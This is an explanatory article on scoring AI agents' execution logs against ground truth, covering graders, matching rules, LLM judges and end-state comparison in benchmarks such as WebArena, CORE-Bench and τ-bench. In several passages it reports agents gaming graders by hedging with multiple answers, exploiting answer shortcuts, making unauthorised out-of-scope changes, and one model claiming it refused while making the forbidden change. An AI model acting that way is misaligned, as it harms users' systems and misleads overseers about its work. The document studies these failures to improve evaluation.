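# Scoring the Execution Logs of AI Agents Against Ground Truth

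## What an execution log records and how it becomes a score

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human help. A language model picks an action, such as opening a web page or querying a database, receives the result, and picks the next action. To compare agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are collections of tasks whose correct results are worked out in advance. An agent's main score is usually the share of these tasks it completed.

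Several programs together produce that figure. The model works within a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. Both run within an evaluation harness, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines as the infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks its model calls and the state of its environment, and handles grading.

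An episode is one attempt by one agent at one task. The harness records it in an execution log, also called a "trajectory", "trace" or "transcript". A grader then compares the episode with the ground truth, which is the reference answer, end state, action sequence or tests that the benchmark's builders prepared. The grader may be a script, a set of tests, another language model or a person. It gives each episode a verdict, usually pass or fail.

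### An invented example: the shop task

The shop task is a made-up example, small enough to score by hand. An agent working in the admin site of an online shop must name January's three best sellers, mark exactly these three as featured, and deliver a bar chart of their sales. The correct products are the Desk Lamp with 14 sales, the Wall Clock with 11 and the Tea Set with 9. The agent makes eight tool calls, and the reference has seven.

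| Step | The agent's call | The reference call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open_report` | `open_report` |
| 2 | `set_dates`: January | `set_dates`: January |
| 3 | `run_report` | `run_report` |
| 4 | `flag`: Desk Lamp | `flag`: Desk Lamp |
| 5 | `flag`: Wall Clock | `flag`: Wall Clock |
| 6 | `flag`: Tea Set | `flag`: Tea Set |
| 7 | `flag`: Tea Tray | (none) |
| 8 | `draw_chart`: Desk Lamp 14, Wall Clock 9, Tea Set 11 | `draw_chart`: Desk Lamp 14, Wall Clock 11, Tea Set 9 |

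The agent then answers, "January's best sellers were the Desk Lamp, the Wall Clock and the Tea Set." The answer is right, but the shop now features four products instead of three, and two bars in the chart are wrong. The episode is therefore incorrect under the task's terms, although an owner who read only the answer would be satisfied.

### From the run to the stored verdict

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. For the shop task, the inputs are the instructions, the list of tools, any system prompt and the conditions for stopping the loop. The execution consists of the eight calls, what the site returned after each, and any reasoning the model wrote between calls. The outputs are the answer, the chart and the grading. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also lists metadata such as timestamps, token counts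 and error codes. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add text that the model reads.

Messages and calls alone may not show whether the agent did the job. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, since an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. So the shop's log should include the list of featured products as it stood after the eighth call. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) also counts database writes and file changes as part of a complete trajectory.

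What the log records matters even more when a run is graded after it ends. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can write a log without scores, and a separate command can grade it later, with a different grader if needed. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* recommends grading separately for people who are still developing a grader, so that they don't have to run the agent again. A grader run later can use only what the log recorded or what it can rebuild by replaying the calls.

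In an interactive benchmark, the grader starts when the episode ends. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) explains that the episode ends only when the agent or a simulated user makes a particular move, such as calling a tool that closes the conversation. If a scaffold closes its conversations some other way, the grader may never run, and the pipeline usually stores the missing grade as a failure. Suppose the shop benchmark expects a call to `finish`, but the agent writes its sentence and stops. The log could show a zero even with a flawless chart and the right three flags.

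Benchmarks differ on what ends an episode. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), sending a message never does. The agent must send a separate termination signal to a reserved recipient that never replies, so that a question to the customer cannot end the episode before the customer receives it. In *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a reply that contains text and no tool call ends the episode. *AGIBenchmark* also records exactly one reason for each episode's ending, and that reason determines what happens next.

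| How the episode ended | What follows |
|---|---|
| The agent called `finish` | The grader scores the final state |
| The agent replied with text only, ran out of output before acting, sent a tool call that the server could not parse, or repeated itself until a detector stopped it | The grader scores the final state, and the episode counts |
| The agent hit a limit on requests, output, tool calls or time, with a state left to score | The grader scores the final state, and the episode counts |
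| The server or framework failed, no scorable state remained, or the cause fits no category | The harness reruns the episode once with the same random seed and keeps both records |
| The task's own code raised an exception | The builders treat it as a defect in the task |

Inspect handles limits much as AGIBenchmark does. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, an episode that reaches a limit ends early and still receives a score, nearly always "incorrect".

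The grader compares different things for different tasks. A script can match the answer against a string, inspect the database or run tests, and a second language model can grade the answer against written criteria. Anthropic describes scripts as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It describes language models as flexible, but says they need to be calibrated against human graders. It considers human graders the gold standard, though expensive and slow.

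A grader that checks the end state often determines the correct state by replaying the reference actions in the same environment the agent used. Liu warns that the environment may append the replayed actions to the same list as the agent's own. The shop log would then show fifteen calls, eight from the agent and seven from the grader, with no way to distinguish them. Liu recommends tagging every action with its producer (agent, simulated user or grader) and running the replay in a separate environment, or at least recording it in a separate list.

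The harness then stores the verdict. UK AISI's *Log Files* documents a format in which each sample holds an input, an output, a target (the ground truth) and a score. The file also carries aggregate results and a status showing whether the run succeeded. If a reviewer corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the file keeps the old value, the reviewer's name and the reason. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision as well. That seems right, since nobody can check a verdict later without them.

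Averaging is mostly simple, since it only requires dividing the number of passes by the number of episodes, but the result depends on which episodes are counted. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four episodes: one correct, one incorrect, one in which the scoring code crashed, and one in which a grader model returned something that the software could not read as a verdict. Inspect excludes the last two and reports 1/2, while a harness that stored every missing grade as a failure would report 1/4.

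UK AISI's *Handling Errors* covers another option, which is to grade whatever state an episode had reached when it broke. If the third episode had crashed while the agent was still working, and its unfinished state had failed, the figure would be 1/3. Each of these figures is correct under its own rule, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which rule produced it.

### Why an agent is harder to mark than a multiple-choice test

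A multiple-choice test needs little of this machinery, because the grader only has to compare the model's letter with the letter in the key once. Liu notes that in question-answering benchmarks generally, the grading code rarely depends on anything the model did before answering. An agent's actions, however, can determine whether grading happens at all.

Even the shop task has many correct paths. After running the report, an agent can flag the three products and draw the chart in any order, which gives 24 correct sequences. A grader that accepted only the reference's seven calls in their original order would fail 23 of them. It would also fail an agent that added up January's orders itself instead of using the report.

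The outputs have no fixed form either. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the categorical labels of multiple-choice datasets with the text, code and file edits that agents produce, which need specially designed checks. The shop agent wrote a sentence where the reference has three names. Anyone with the sales figures would spot the two wrong bars in its chart, but a program that compares text would miss them because the chart is an image.

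The same paper defines two conditions for a rigorous evaluation. Task validity holds if an agent can complete the task when, and only when, it has the ability that the benchmark targets. Outcome validity holds if the grader returns a pass when, and only when, the agent completed the task. If the shop already featured the three best sellers when the episode began, an agent could meet that requirement by doing nothing, which would weaken task validity. Outcome validity would be weaker if the grader checked that the three best sellers were featured but didn't check for a fourth product.

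A builder can catch some of these faults before testing any agent. For AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every task, using only the tools an agent has, and required it to earn full marks. They also required that an agent that calls `finish` immediately not be counted as completing the task. They then scripted four to ten deliberately wrong solutions per task, each of which had to fail on exactly the point it was built to get wrong. For the shop task, one script could flag the Tea Tray, another could swap two bars, and a third could report December's sales. Passing these checks shows that the task and its grader are consistent, but it is weaker evidence about episodes that nobody foresaw.

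### Verdict against truth

A grader can still misjudge an episode, and published graders err in both directions. Measuring how often they err requires establishing the truth without relying on the grader. To check automated labels of logs, Dubois and colleagues suggest using one careful human annotator for objective questions and several for subjective ones, ideally without showing them the automated result. Comparing the grader's verdicts with these human labels gives four cases.

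| | Episode correct | Episode incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | True positive | False positive |
| Grader fails it | False negative | True negative |

The shop episode belongs in the right-hand column. A grader that checks only the answer, and does so sensibly, passes the episode, which is a false positive. A grader that requires an exact match to the bare list of names fails it. This counts as a true negative, even though the grader failed the episode for its answer, the only part the agent got right.

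Two rates summarise the table. Sensitivity is the share of correct episodes that the grader passes, or true positives / (true positives + false negatives). Specificity is the share of incorrect episodes that it fails, or true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).

In an invented set of 100 episodes, 20 are correct. A grader passes 15 of those 20 and 5 of the 80 incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 15/20 = 0.75 and its specificity is 75/80, or about 0.94. The grader passes 20 episodes in total, giving an accuracy rate of 20%. This matches the true rate even though ten verdicts are wrong, because the five errors in each direction cancel out.

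This grader agrees with the truth on 90 episodes out of 100. That sounds good until one considers a script that fails every episode unread, which would agree on 80. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each passed episodes at its usual rate but chose them at random. The grader passes 20% of episodes and 20% are correct, so the two would agree on "pass" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and on "fail" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Observed agreement is 0.90, so the corrected figure is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. For the script that fails everything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 0.80, so the corrected figure is 0.

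The measure above is Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate. Scott's pi uses the average of the two pass rates for both raters. For the grader above, the two rates are equal, so pi is also 0.69. For the script, the average pass rate is 10%, so chance agreement rises to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and pi falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

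## Comparing the final answer with a reference answer

Many agent tasks end with a short piece of text, such as a name, a date, a price or a list. The easiest way to grade that text is to write down the correct answer in advance and compare the two. But a correct answer can often be written in many ways, so the comparison needs a rule about which differences matter. Loosening the rule lets more correct answers pass, but it can also let wrong ones through.

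The shop agent's final answer was "January's best sellers were the Desk Lamp, the Wall Clock and the Tea Set." This answer is right even though the episode as a whole is not, so a grader that checks only the answer should pass it.

### Exact match and required substrings

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other websites, along with 812 tasks for agents to do on them. For tasks where the agent has to find information, it defines three comparison functions. The strictest, `exact_match`, passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. In one task, the agent has to find the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference is "Samantha Jones". This rule almost never passes a wrong answer unless the reference itself is wrong, but it fails "The customer is Samantha Jones" because of the extra words, and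 it fails the shop agent's sentence for the same reason.

The second function, `must_include`, passes any answer that contains the reference text. A task can require several strings. For example, one task asks for a customer's name and email address, and the answer must contain both, whatever the surrounding wording. The shop agent's sentence passes if the required strings are the three product names.

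An answer that lists every product in the shop also passes, as does "The Desk Lamp, the Wall Clock and the Tea Set sold worst", because the function checks only that the names are there. Short references are riskier. If the question is how many Tea Sets the shop sold, the reference "9" also occurs in "19" and "90". Zhu, Jin and colleagues, whose conditions for rigorous benchmarks appeared above, estimated that WebArena counts too many successes overall.

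*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem, which the team discovered in July 2026. Their benchmark gives agents tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, and a judge model marks each answer against a list of criteria. The criteria checked only whether the correct information was present, so models could raise their scores by "scattergunning", the team's term for offering several answers to a question that had only one correct answer.

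They tightened the tasks, warned the agents in the prompt, and introduced a judge that gives zero for any criterion on which the agent hedged. On hand-labelled criteria, the stricter judge wrongly failed 8.0% of correct work, up from 5.3%. The team accepted this because the judge was much better at detecting hedged answers. Some older models lost over 20% on the main score despite the warning.

### Normalising both texts first

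Normalisation rewrites the answer and the reference in the same way before the comparison to remove unimportant differences. This makes exact match less brittle, but each step can introduce new errors.

| Step | A correct answer it rescues | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore case | "desk lamp" for "Desk Lamp" | "US" and "us" become the same |
| Unify Unicode characters | A non-breaking space for an ordinary one | Some variants remain different |
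| Remove punctuation | "Desk Lamp." for "Desk Lamp" | "1.5" becomes "15", and "-5" becomes "5" |
| Turn number words into digits | "three" for "3" | A search for "1" finds "the blue one" |
| Require word boundaries | (none: this step makes a substring search stricter) | "Desk Lamps" no longer contains "Desk Lamp" |

The last step is worth having despite its cost, since it stops "9" from matching "19".

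Equivalent answers can still differ after Unicode normalisation. *v1.0.0*, the software company ServiceNow's notes on a revised version of WebArena, includes "Quest Lumaflex™ Band" as an example answer. The common normal form NFKC turns the trademark sign into the letters "TM", so an agent that leaves out the sign would still fail unless the grader deletes it before normalising. NFKC also doesn't convert curly apostrophes to straight ones, so the two still don't match.

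GAIA, Mialon and colleagues' 2023 benchmark for general-purpose assistants, uses different comparison rules for different types of reference answer. If the reference is a number, GAIA's scorer strips dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer and compares the values. If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list, splits both texts and compares the elements in order. For any other reference, it ignores spaces, case and punctuation.

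This near-exact match correctly treats "$1,200" and "1200" as equal. It fails "17 lamps" when the reference is 17, and it passes "34" when the reference is the score "3-4", because the scorer removes the hyphen. The shop agent's sentence also fails, because the scorer splits it at its one comma into two pieces and the reference has three. GAIA's prompt tells agents to finish with a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list, so an agent that followed the instructions would have sent only the names.

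### Sets and lists

The shop's question asks for three products in no particular order, so its answer is a set. A set comparison passes an answer if it contains every reference item and no others. To apply it to a sentence, the grader first has to extract the items, which in the shop it can do by searching the sentence for every name in the catalogue. The comparison then passes the agent's sentence, which names exactly the three correct products, and fails an answer that lists the whole catalogue.

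| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Required substrings | Set comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Desk Lamp, Wall Clock, Tea Set" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent's sentence | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Tea Set, Desk Lamp, Wall Clock" | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Every product in the shop | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "Desk Lamp, Wall Clock, Tea Set. The Tea Tray came fourth." | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail |

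Set comparison introduces the false negative in the last row, where the grader counts the Tea Tray as a fourth answer even though the extra sentence mentioning it is harmless. Set comparison also passes an answer claiming that the three products sold worst, since it compares only names. Both problems come from extracting a set from prose, and they mostly disappear if the agent returns a list.

Whether order matters depends on the question. If the owner had asked for a ranking, the third row would be wrong, but a set comparison would accept it. GAIA's scorer makes the opposite error and fails a reordered list even when any order is acceptable. The evaluator also has to decide whether duplicates count, because a set comparison ignores them, but a list of January's orders may correctly contain the same product twice.

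### Why the task has to state the format

Exact comparison is fair only if the agent knows what form the answer should take. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that a review of 229 WebArena tasks found evaluation issues in 59. A common issue was the use of `exact_match` when the agent had not been told to return only the answer. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026) also notes that formatting can change the score without changing what the agent achieved.

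For example, a WebArena task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. ServiceNow quotes an agent that gave a street, town, county, state, postcode and country for Buffalo-Niagara airport. A person would probably accept that as a full address, but the result of a string comparison depends on which parts the reference includes. The revised task instead asks for each airport's name, state and postcode. ServiceNow's example answer in the new format lists two airports, so the agent's answer was also missing an airport, which was harder to notice when the address format was unclear.

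ServiceNow's revision, *WebArena Verified*, applies the same idea to the whole benchmark. The team audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks, clarified ambiguous instructions, and replaced substring matching with comparisons that take the type of each value into account. It also dropped the model judge that WebArena used for some answers. Under the current format, the answer half of the shop task would look like this:

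```json
{
  "task_type": "RETRIEVE",
  "status": "SUCCESS",
  "retrieved_data": ["Desk Lamp", "Wall Clock", "Tea Set"],
  "error_details": null
}
```

ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation explains the extra fields. The original benchmark includes impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the site doesn't list, and its reference answer for all of them is "N/A". The new status field has separate codes for a missing item, a refused permission and invalid data, so an agent has to report what went wrong. But the format allows returned data only for retrieval tasks. The shop task requires both a change to the site and an answer, so a builder would have to split it in two.

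Some questions can't be given a fixed answer format without changing what they test. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives the example of a task that asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A script can check that answer exactly, but the agent now has to filter by rating instead of judging what counts as a main criticism. If a benchmark rewrites enough of its questions this way, its scores become more reliable but cover a narrower range of abilities.

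The new grader reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent that the team evaluated. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) later chose it as more stable and reproducible than the original. *Web$hell* (2026) used it on 789 tasks, leaving out 23 that needed a copy of Wikipedia its researchers could not download.

A drawback of strict formats is that an agent can find the right answer and still fail by putting it in the wrong field. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely struggle to produce valid JSON, which seems right, but the field names have changed between versions of its documentation, so an agent prompted with the old names could fail every retrieval task. The "Hard" subset has also changed, from 137 tasks in the paper's abstract to 258 in ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, the page for its software package.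 Anyone comparing two scores should check that they come from the same release.

### Numbers with a tolerance

Two correct calculations can differ in their last digits, so comparing numbers as text rejects some correct answers. The usual remedy is to accept any number within a tolerance of the reference. The right tolerance depends on the quantity. Ten percent may suit a measured running time, but for the shop's 11 Wall Clock sales it would also accept 10 and 12, which are miscounts.

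Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, derived the tolerance from data. Their benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agent receives a paper's code, gets it to run, and answers questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a trained model. Some programs involve randomness, so the team ran each one three times by hand and accepted any numeric answer within a 95% prediction interval. If the runs vary according to a normal distribution, a new run should land in such an interval 95% of the time. The formula is:

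mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution that grows as the number of runs shrinks. With three runs, t is 4.303. If their accuracies are 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the mean is 0.82 and s is 0.01, so the margin is 4.303 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.050. The grader accepts anything from 0.770 to 0.870.

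The interval is wide, even though the runs stayed within 0.02 of each other. An agent that read 0.86 from the wrong row of a results table would pass. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to between 0.796 and 0.844.

The opposite problem arises when the three runs are identical. Then s is 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. If all three runs gave 0.82, an answer of 0.8200001 fails. This was common, because only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. A task passes only if all its answers are right, so a tiny difference in one answer could fail an otherwise perfect reproduction.

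### Asking a model whether two answers mean the same

When a correct answer can take too many forms for any string rule, the grader can ask a language model whether the answer and the reference are equivalent. WebArena's third function, `fuzzy_match`, did this with GPT-4. The prompt told GPT-4 to label each answer correct, incorrect or partially correct, and only "correct" earned the point. In one task, the agent must find the walking and driving times between two places, and the references are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". The model can accept "2 hours 58 minutes" as the walking time, and it can reject an answer that swaps the two times, which a substring search would accept.

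Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also tested GPT-4 on 900 dates and 900 durations in various formats, and it made no errors. Of the 82 tasks that used the function, 49 had a date or duration as the answer, and an ordinary date parser could compare most of those without a model. The other 33 tasks required harder judgements, and the evidence for those is weaker because it comes only from whichever of the 40 manual checks covered them.

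A builder can also use a model to check a grading script rather than replace it. Ishmam and Marino (2026) did this in *TimeWarp* for a benchmark that presents the same websites in six designs from different eras. Each task has its own verifier, assembled from functions like WebArena's, and nearly all grading runs without a model. The verifiers gave the same result as a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs by a "teacher" agent, which produced training data for other agents.

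That is a good result, but the sample makes it less impressive. The judge passed 757 of the teacher's 768 runs, so a script that passed every run would have agreed with the judge on 98.6% of them. The reported 99.87% corresponds to one disagreement, which would make Cohen's kappa about 0.95, but with only 11 failures, the sample gives little evidence about whether the verifiers pass wrong answers. The teacher also received a human-edited plan and the desired outcome, which was usually the reference answer, so it probably stayed close to the reference's wording. An agent that has never seen the reference may not.

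The method is still worth copying because one pass by a model judge produces a short list of disagreements for a person to read.

### When an agent's developer changes the grader

Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) at H Company, which develops web agents, took the opposite approach to ServiceNow. In *Surfer 2*, they replaced WebArena's string checks with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. They expected the judges to be stricter on the 176 tasks that used `must_include`, where a wrong answer could pass if it contained the right words, and more lenient on the 45 that used `exact_match`. They also corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders when the site had 21.

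Their agent scored 69.6%, which they presented as a new record. It scored 67.4% without the 71 corrections, so the corrections added 2.2 points. The paper gives no score under WebArena's original string checks, so a reader can't tell whether the five judges raised or lowered the score, or by how much. The 69.6% also isn't directly comparable with earlier agents' scores unless the same judges scored those agents. The paper puts the error rate of model-based evaluation at 5–10%, and voting may not reduce it much if five copies of one model make the same mistakes.

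None of this implies bad faith, since some of the labels were plainly wrong and leaving them alone would have penalised correct work. But developers tend to know their own agent's failures well, and they have more reason to look for grading errors that lowered its score than for ones that raised it. Such a change would be much easier to trust if they reported the agent's score under both the old and new graders, and regraded the stored logs of competing agents with the new one.

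### How CORE-Bench's score rose from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench's developers changed its grader after an outsider found errors in it. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark's hardest level using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, instead of the CORE-Bench team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Sayash Kapoor announced the outcome on December 3, 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

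| Scaffold | Grading | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% |

The model is the same in all three rows. The first 36 points came with a change of scaffold. The remaining 17 came from regrading answers the agent had already given, so they reflect no change in its abilities.

Nine of the 45 tasks had faults, eight of them in the grading. In some of the eight, the manual runs had all given identical results, so the grader's accepted interval had zero width and it penalised tiny floating-point differences. In the others, the question was ambiguous and the grader rejected a valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to these eight tasks and marked them all correct. It removed the ninth task because the code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The agent then failed two of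 the remaining 44 tasks.

The table may overstate the effect of the scaffold. CORE-Agent's 42% also came from the faulty grader, and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a corrected score only for the Claude Code run. If CORE-Agent lost passes to the same errors, the true gap between the scaffolds could be smaller than 36 points. The effect of the scaffold also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% with CORE-Agent and 62% with Claude Code, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code.

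Nobody noticed the errors sooner because, when the benchmark came out, the best agent solved about 21% of the hardest tasks and most failures were real. A grader can wrongly fail an agent only when the agent has found the right answer. If a grader passes 80% of correct episodes, it lowers the score of an agent whose true success rate is 20% by 4 percentage points, and that of an agent whose true rate is 95% by 19 points. The same grader therefore seems adequate while agents are weak, but becomes the main obstacle to a higher score as they improve.

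Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, turned the manual corrections into a new version, CORE-Bench v1.1. They made four changes to the grading script:

- It accepts answers very slightly outside the prediction interval, using the default tolerance of the function `isclose` in the NumPy library. Around 0.82, that is roughly 0.000008.
- It accepts an unrounded result where the reference is a rounded one. The first change wouldn't cover this, since 0.8237 is much too far from 0.82.
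- It treats the logical value `True` and the word "True" as the same answer.
- It accepts more than one answer to certain questions. One asks for the colour of a line that appears in two plots in different colours, and another has three p-values that all fit the description.

They also searched the agents' logs for faults in the tasks. A language model flagged suspicious episodes, and people read those and every failed episode.

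| Fault | Tasks affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the reference is the lowest |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on "a test dataset" without identifying it |
| Grading error | 7 | A text file holds the unrounded value, and the reference comes from a figure that rounds it |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data is no longer online |
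| Answer available without running the code | 20 | A file in the repository already contains the result |

Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 had at least one of these problems. The team removed 16 of them, edited the other 15 and added 10 new tasks, for a total of 39.

Three identical runs don't prove that a program always gives the same result. In one case, a script gave the same answer in all three manual runs during construction. Several agents later failed the question without any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the script twice more and found that its answer varied.

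On v1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% with Claude Code and 82.1% with CORE-Agent. The gap had fallen from 36 points to under 8, or three tasks out of 39. Better grading can't explain the whole change, since the tasks had also changed and the two scaffolds ran with different time limits and reasoning settings. Still, the smaller gap suggests that less of the original 36-point difference was due to the scaffolds than it seemed.

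The 20 shortcuts are the opposite kind of error, because they let an agent pass without doing the work. The December correction could not have found them, since it looked only at answers that the grader had failed. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default colour order without reproducing anything. Another asked for a number that the agent could get by counting rows in a data file. The answers were correct, so any of the comparison rules above would have passed them.

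## Checking the state an agent leaves behind and the code it wrote

The shop task also asks the agent to change the shop, and a grader can't tell from the agent's answer whether it did. The grader has to compare the state of the database, files or website at the end of the episode with the state they should be in. Similarly, the usual way to learn whether a program works is to run it against tests.

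### Building the expected state

Builders seldom write out the expected state by hand. They write down the reference actions and let the grader run them. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a paper on agents that generate small interfaces to question the user, follows this procedure:

1. Load the task's initial database.
2. Run the reference action with the correct value for every argument. The result is the target state.
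3. Reset a separate copy of the database to the initial state.
4. Run the agent's action on that copy.
5. Compare the two databases in full. A missing, extra or incorrect change fails the episode, and so does an action that doesn't execute.

In the shop task, the only reference calls that change the database are the three `flag` calls. Replaying them gives the "Expected" column below.

| Product | At the start | Expected | After the agent's run |
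|---|---|---|---|
| Desk Lamp | Not featured | Featured | Featured |
| Wall Clock | Not featured | Featured | Featured |
| Tea Set | Not featured | Featured | Featured |
| Tea Tray | Not featured | Not featured | Featured |

A check that looks up only the three best sellers passes the episode, but a full comparison fails it because of the last row. The order of the agent's calls does not affect either method, since all 24 correct orders produce the same table. *WorkBench* (2024), which sets office tasks across five databases, passes any sequence of actions that ends in the right state, even if the agent makes a mistake and then repairs it.

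Many tasks require an agent to give an answer as well as change the state of a system. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and asks about two amounts of money. The agent may read any records and hold the conversation in any way, but the only change to the database must be the correct return, and its replies must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The benchmark scores each of these two checks as 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores, so failing either check gives 0. Under that rule, the shop episode would score 0 overall, because it would get 1 for the answer but 0 for the featured products and 0 for the chart.

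The comparison should skip some columns. If the shop stores the time of each edit, for example, no two runs will match exactly. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) replayed the same actions on freshly loaded databases and found that only the timestamp columns differed. Khurdi's grader skips a short list of such columns and matches rows by their unique identifiers. A builder can make a similar list by running the reference twice and noting which columns change.

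An agent can reach the correct end state and still handle the episode badly. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database the same as if the agent had asked. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) grades by end state for simplicity, and lists efficiency and interaction quality among the things that a single check at the end misses.

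### When more than one end state is correct

Comparing with one target state works only if the task has exactly one correct result. To meet this condition, Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for the simulated customer, ran an agent, read the log and rewrote the instructions wherever two reasonable runs could end differently. For instance, if the instructions didn't say how the customer preferred to pay, the customer might choose a different payment method each time. The team ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a low success rate. A drawback of this method is that the simulated customer has a settled preference about everything, which real customers often don't.

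The alternative is to accept several end states. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) defines success as reaching any one of a set of acceptable final states while preserving the existing state that matters. Suppose the Tea Tray had also sold 9 in January. It would tie with the Tea Set for third place, and a grader with one target state would fail every agent that picked the tray. The builder could list both states or write a rule that exactly three products must be featured and each must have sold at least as many as any product left out. The rule is better when ties are common because the builder doesn't have to list them all.

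In the 2025 study that defined task and outcome validity, Zhu and colleagues found a similar tie in BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. A query can return every country that ties for smallest, or just one of them. Either result answers the question, but BIRD compares it with the result of a single reference query.

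### Checking what should have stayed the same

The three-flag check misses the Tea Tray because it doesn't cover that product. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, and fault WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, for checking only the relevant parts. Newer benchmarks often do better. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a business system with a reference in all of its 507 cases, and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) takes snapshots of the state before and after the episode and compares the difference with a list of expected changes. Its agents receive images as input, but this part of the grading needs no image analysis.

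Khurdi measured how much a narrow check can miss, using EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company with customer-service and IT systems. In the experiment's main task, a change to an IT system needs approval from an advisory board, and the agent should stop and wait. The benchmark's own checks test whether the agent reopened an incident and whether the change still has its original status.

Three models made out-of-scope changes in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of them, the agent edited something other than the status, such as the change's description or implementation plan, and left the status unchanged. The benchmark scored all 18 as successes. Across all the results that Khurdi released for the task, 58 runs included out-of-scope changes. The benchmark failed the 37 in which the status had changed and passed the other 21.

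Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so these figures don't show how often agents cause it in ordinary work. They do show that a check can be perfectly reliable on the columns it covers and useless on the rest. Even a full comparison doesn't show how much each change matters. In one run, a model reassigned 189 cases unrelated to its task, but Khurdi's severity scale rated the run "low" because it scores a run by its worst single change, regardless of how many changes there were.

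Some messages in the same experiment contradicted the state the agent left behind. In 12 of its 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused. A grader that read only the messages would have counted those runs as safe refusals. The behaviour didn't carry over to the two models Khurdi chose to test it on. They damaged the state in 16 runs of the task and claimed to have refused in only one.

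A grader can also score the goal and the side effects separately. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The grader extracts every successful change from the execution log, replays those changes on the initial state and checks whether the result meets the goal. It then compares each change with a list of those the user authorised. For the shop agent, the grader would report that the three best sellers are featured and that one change, to the Tea Tray, was unauthorised, which is more useful to the owner than "fail".

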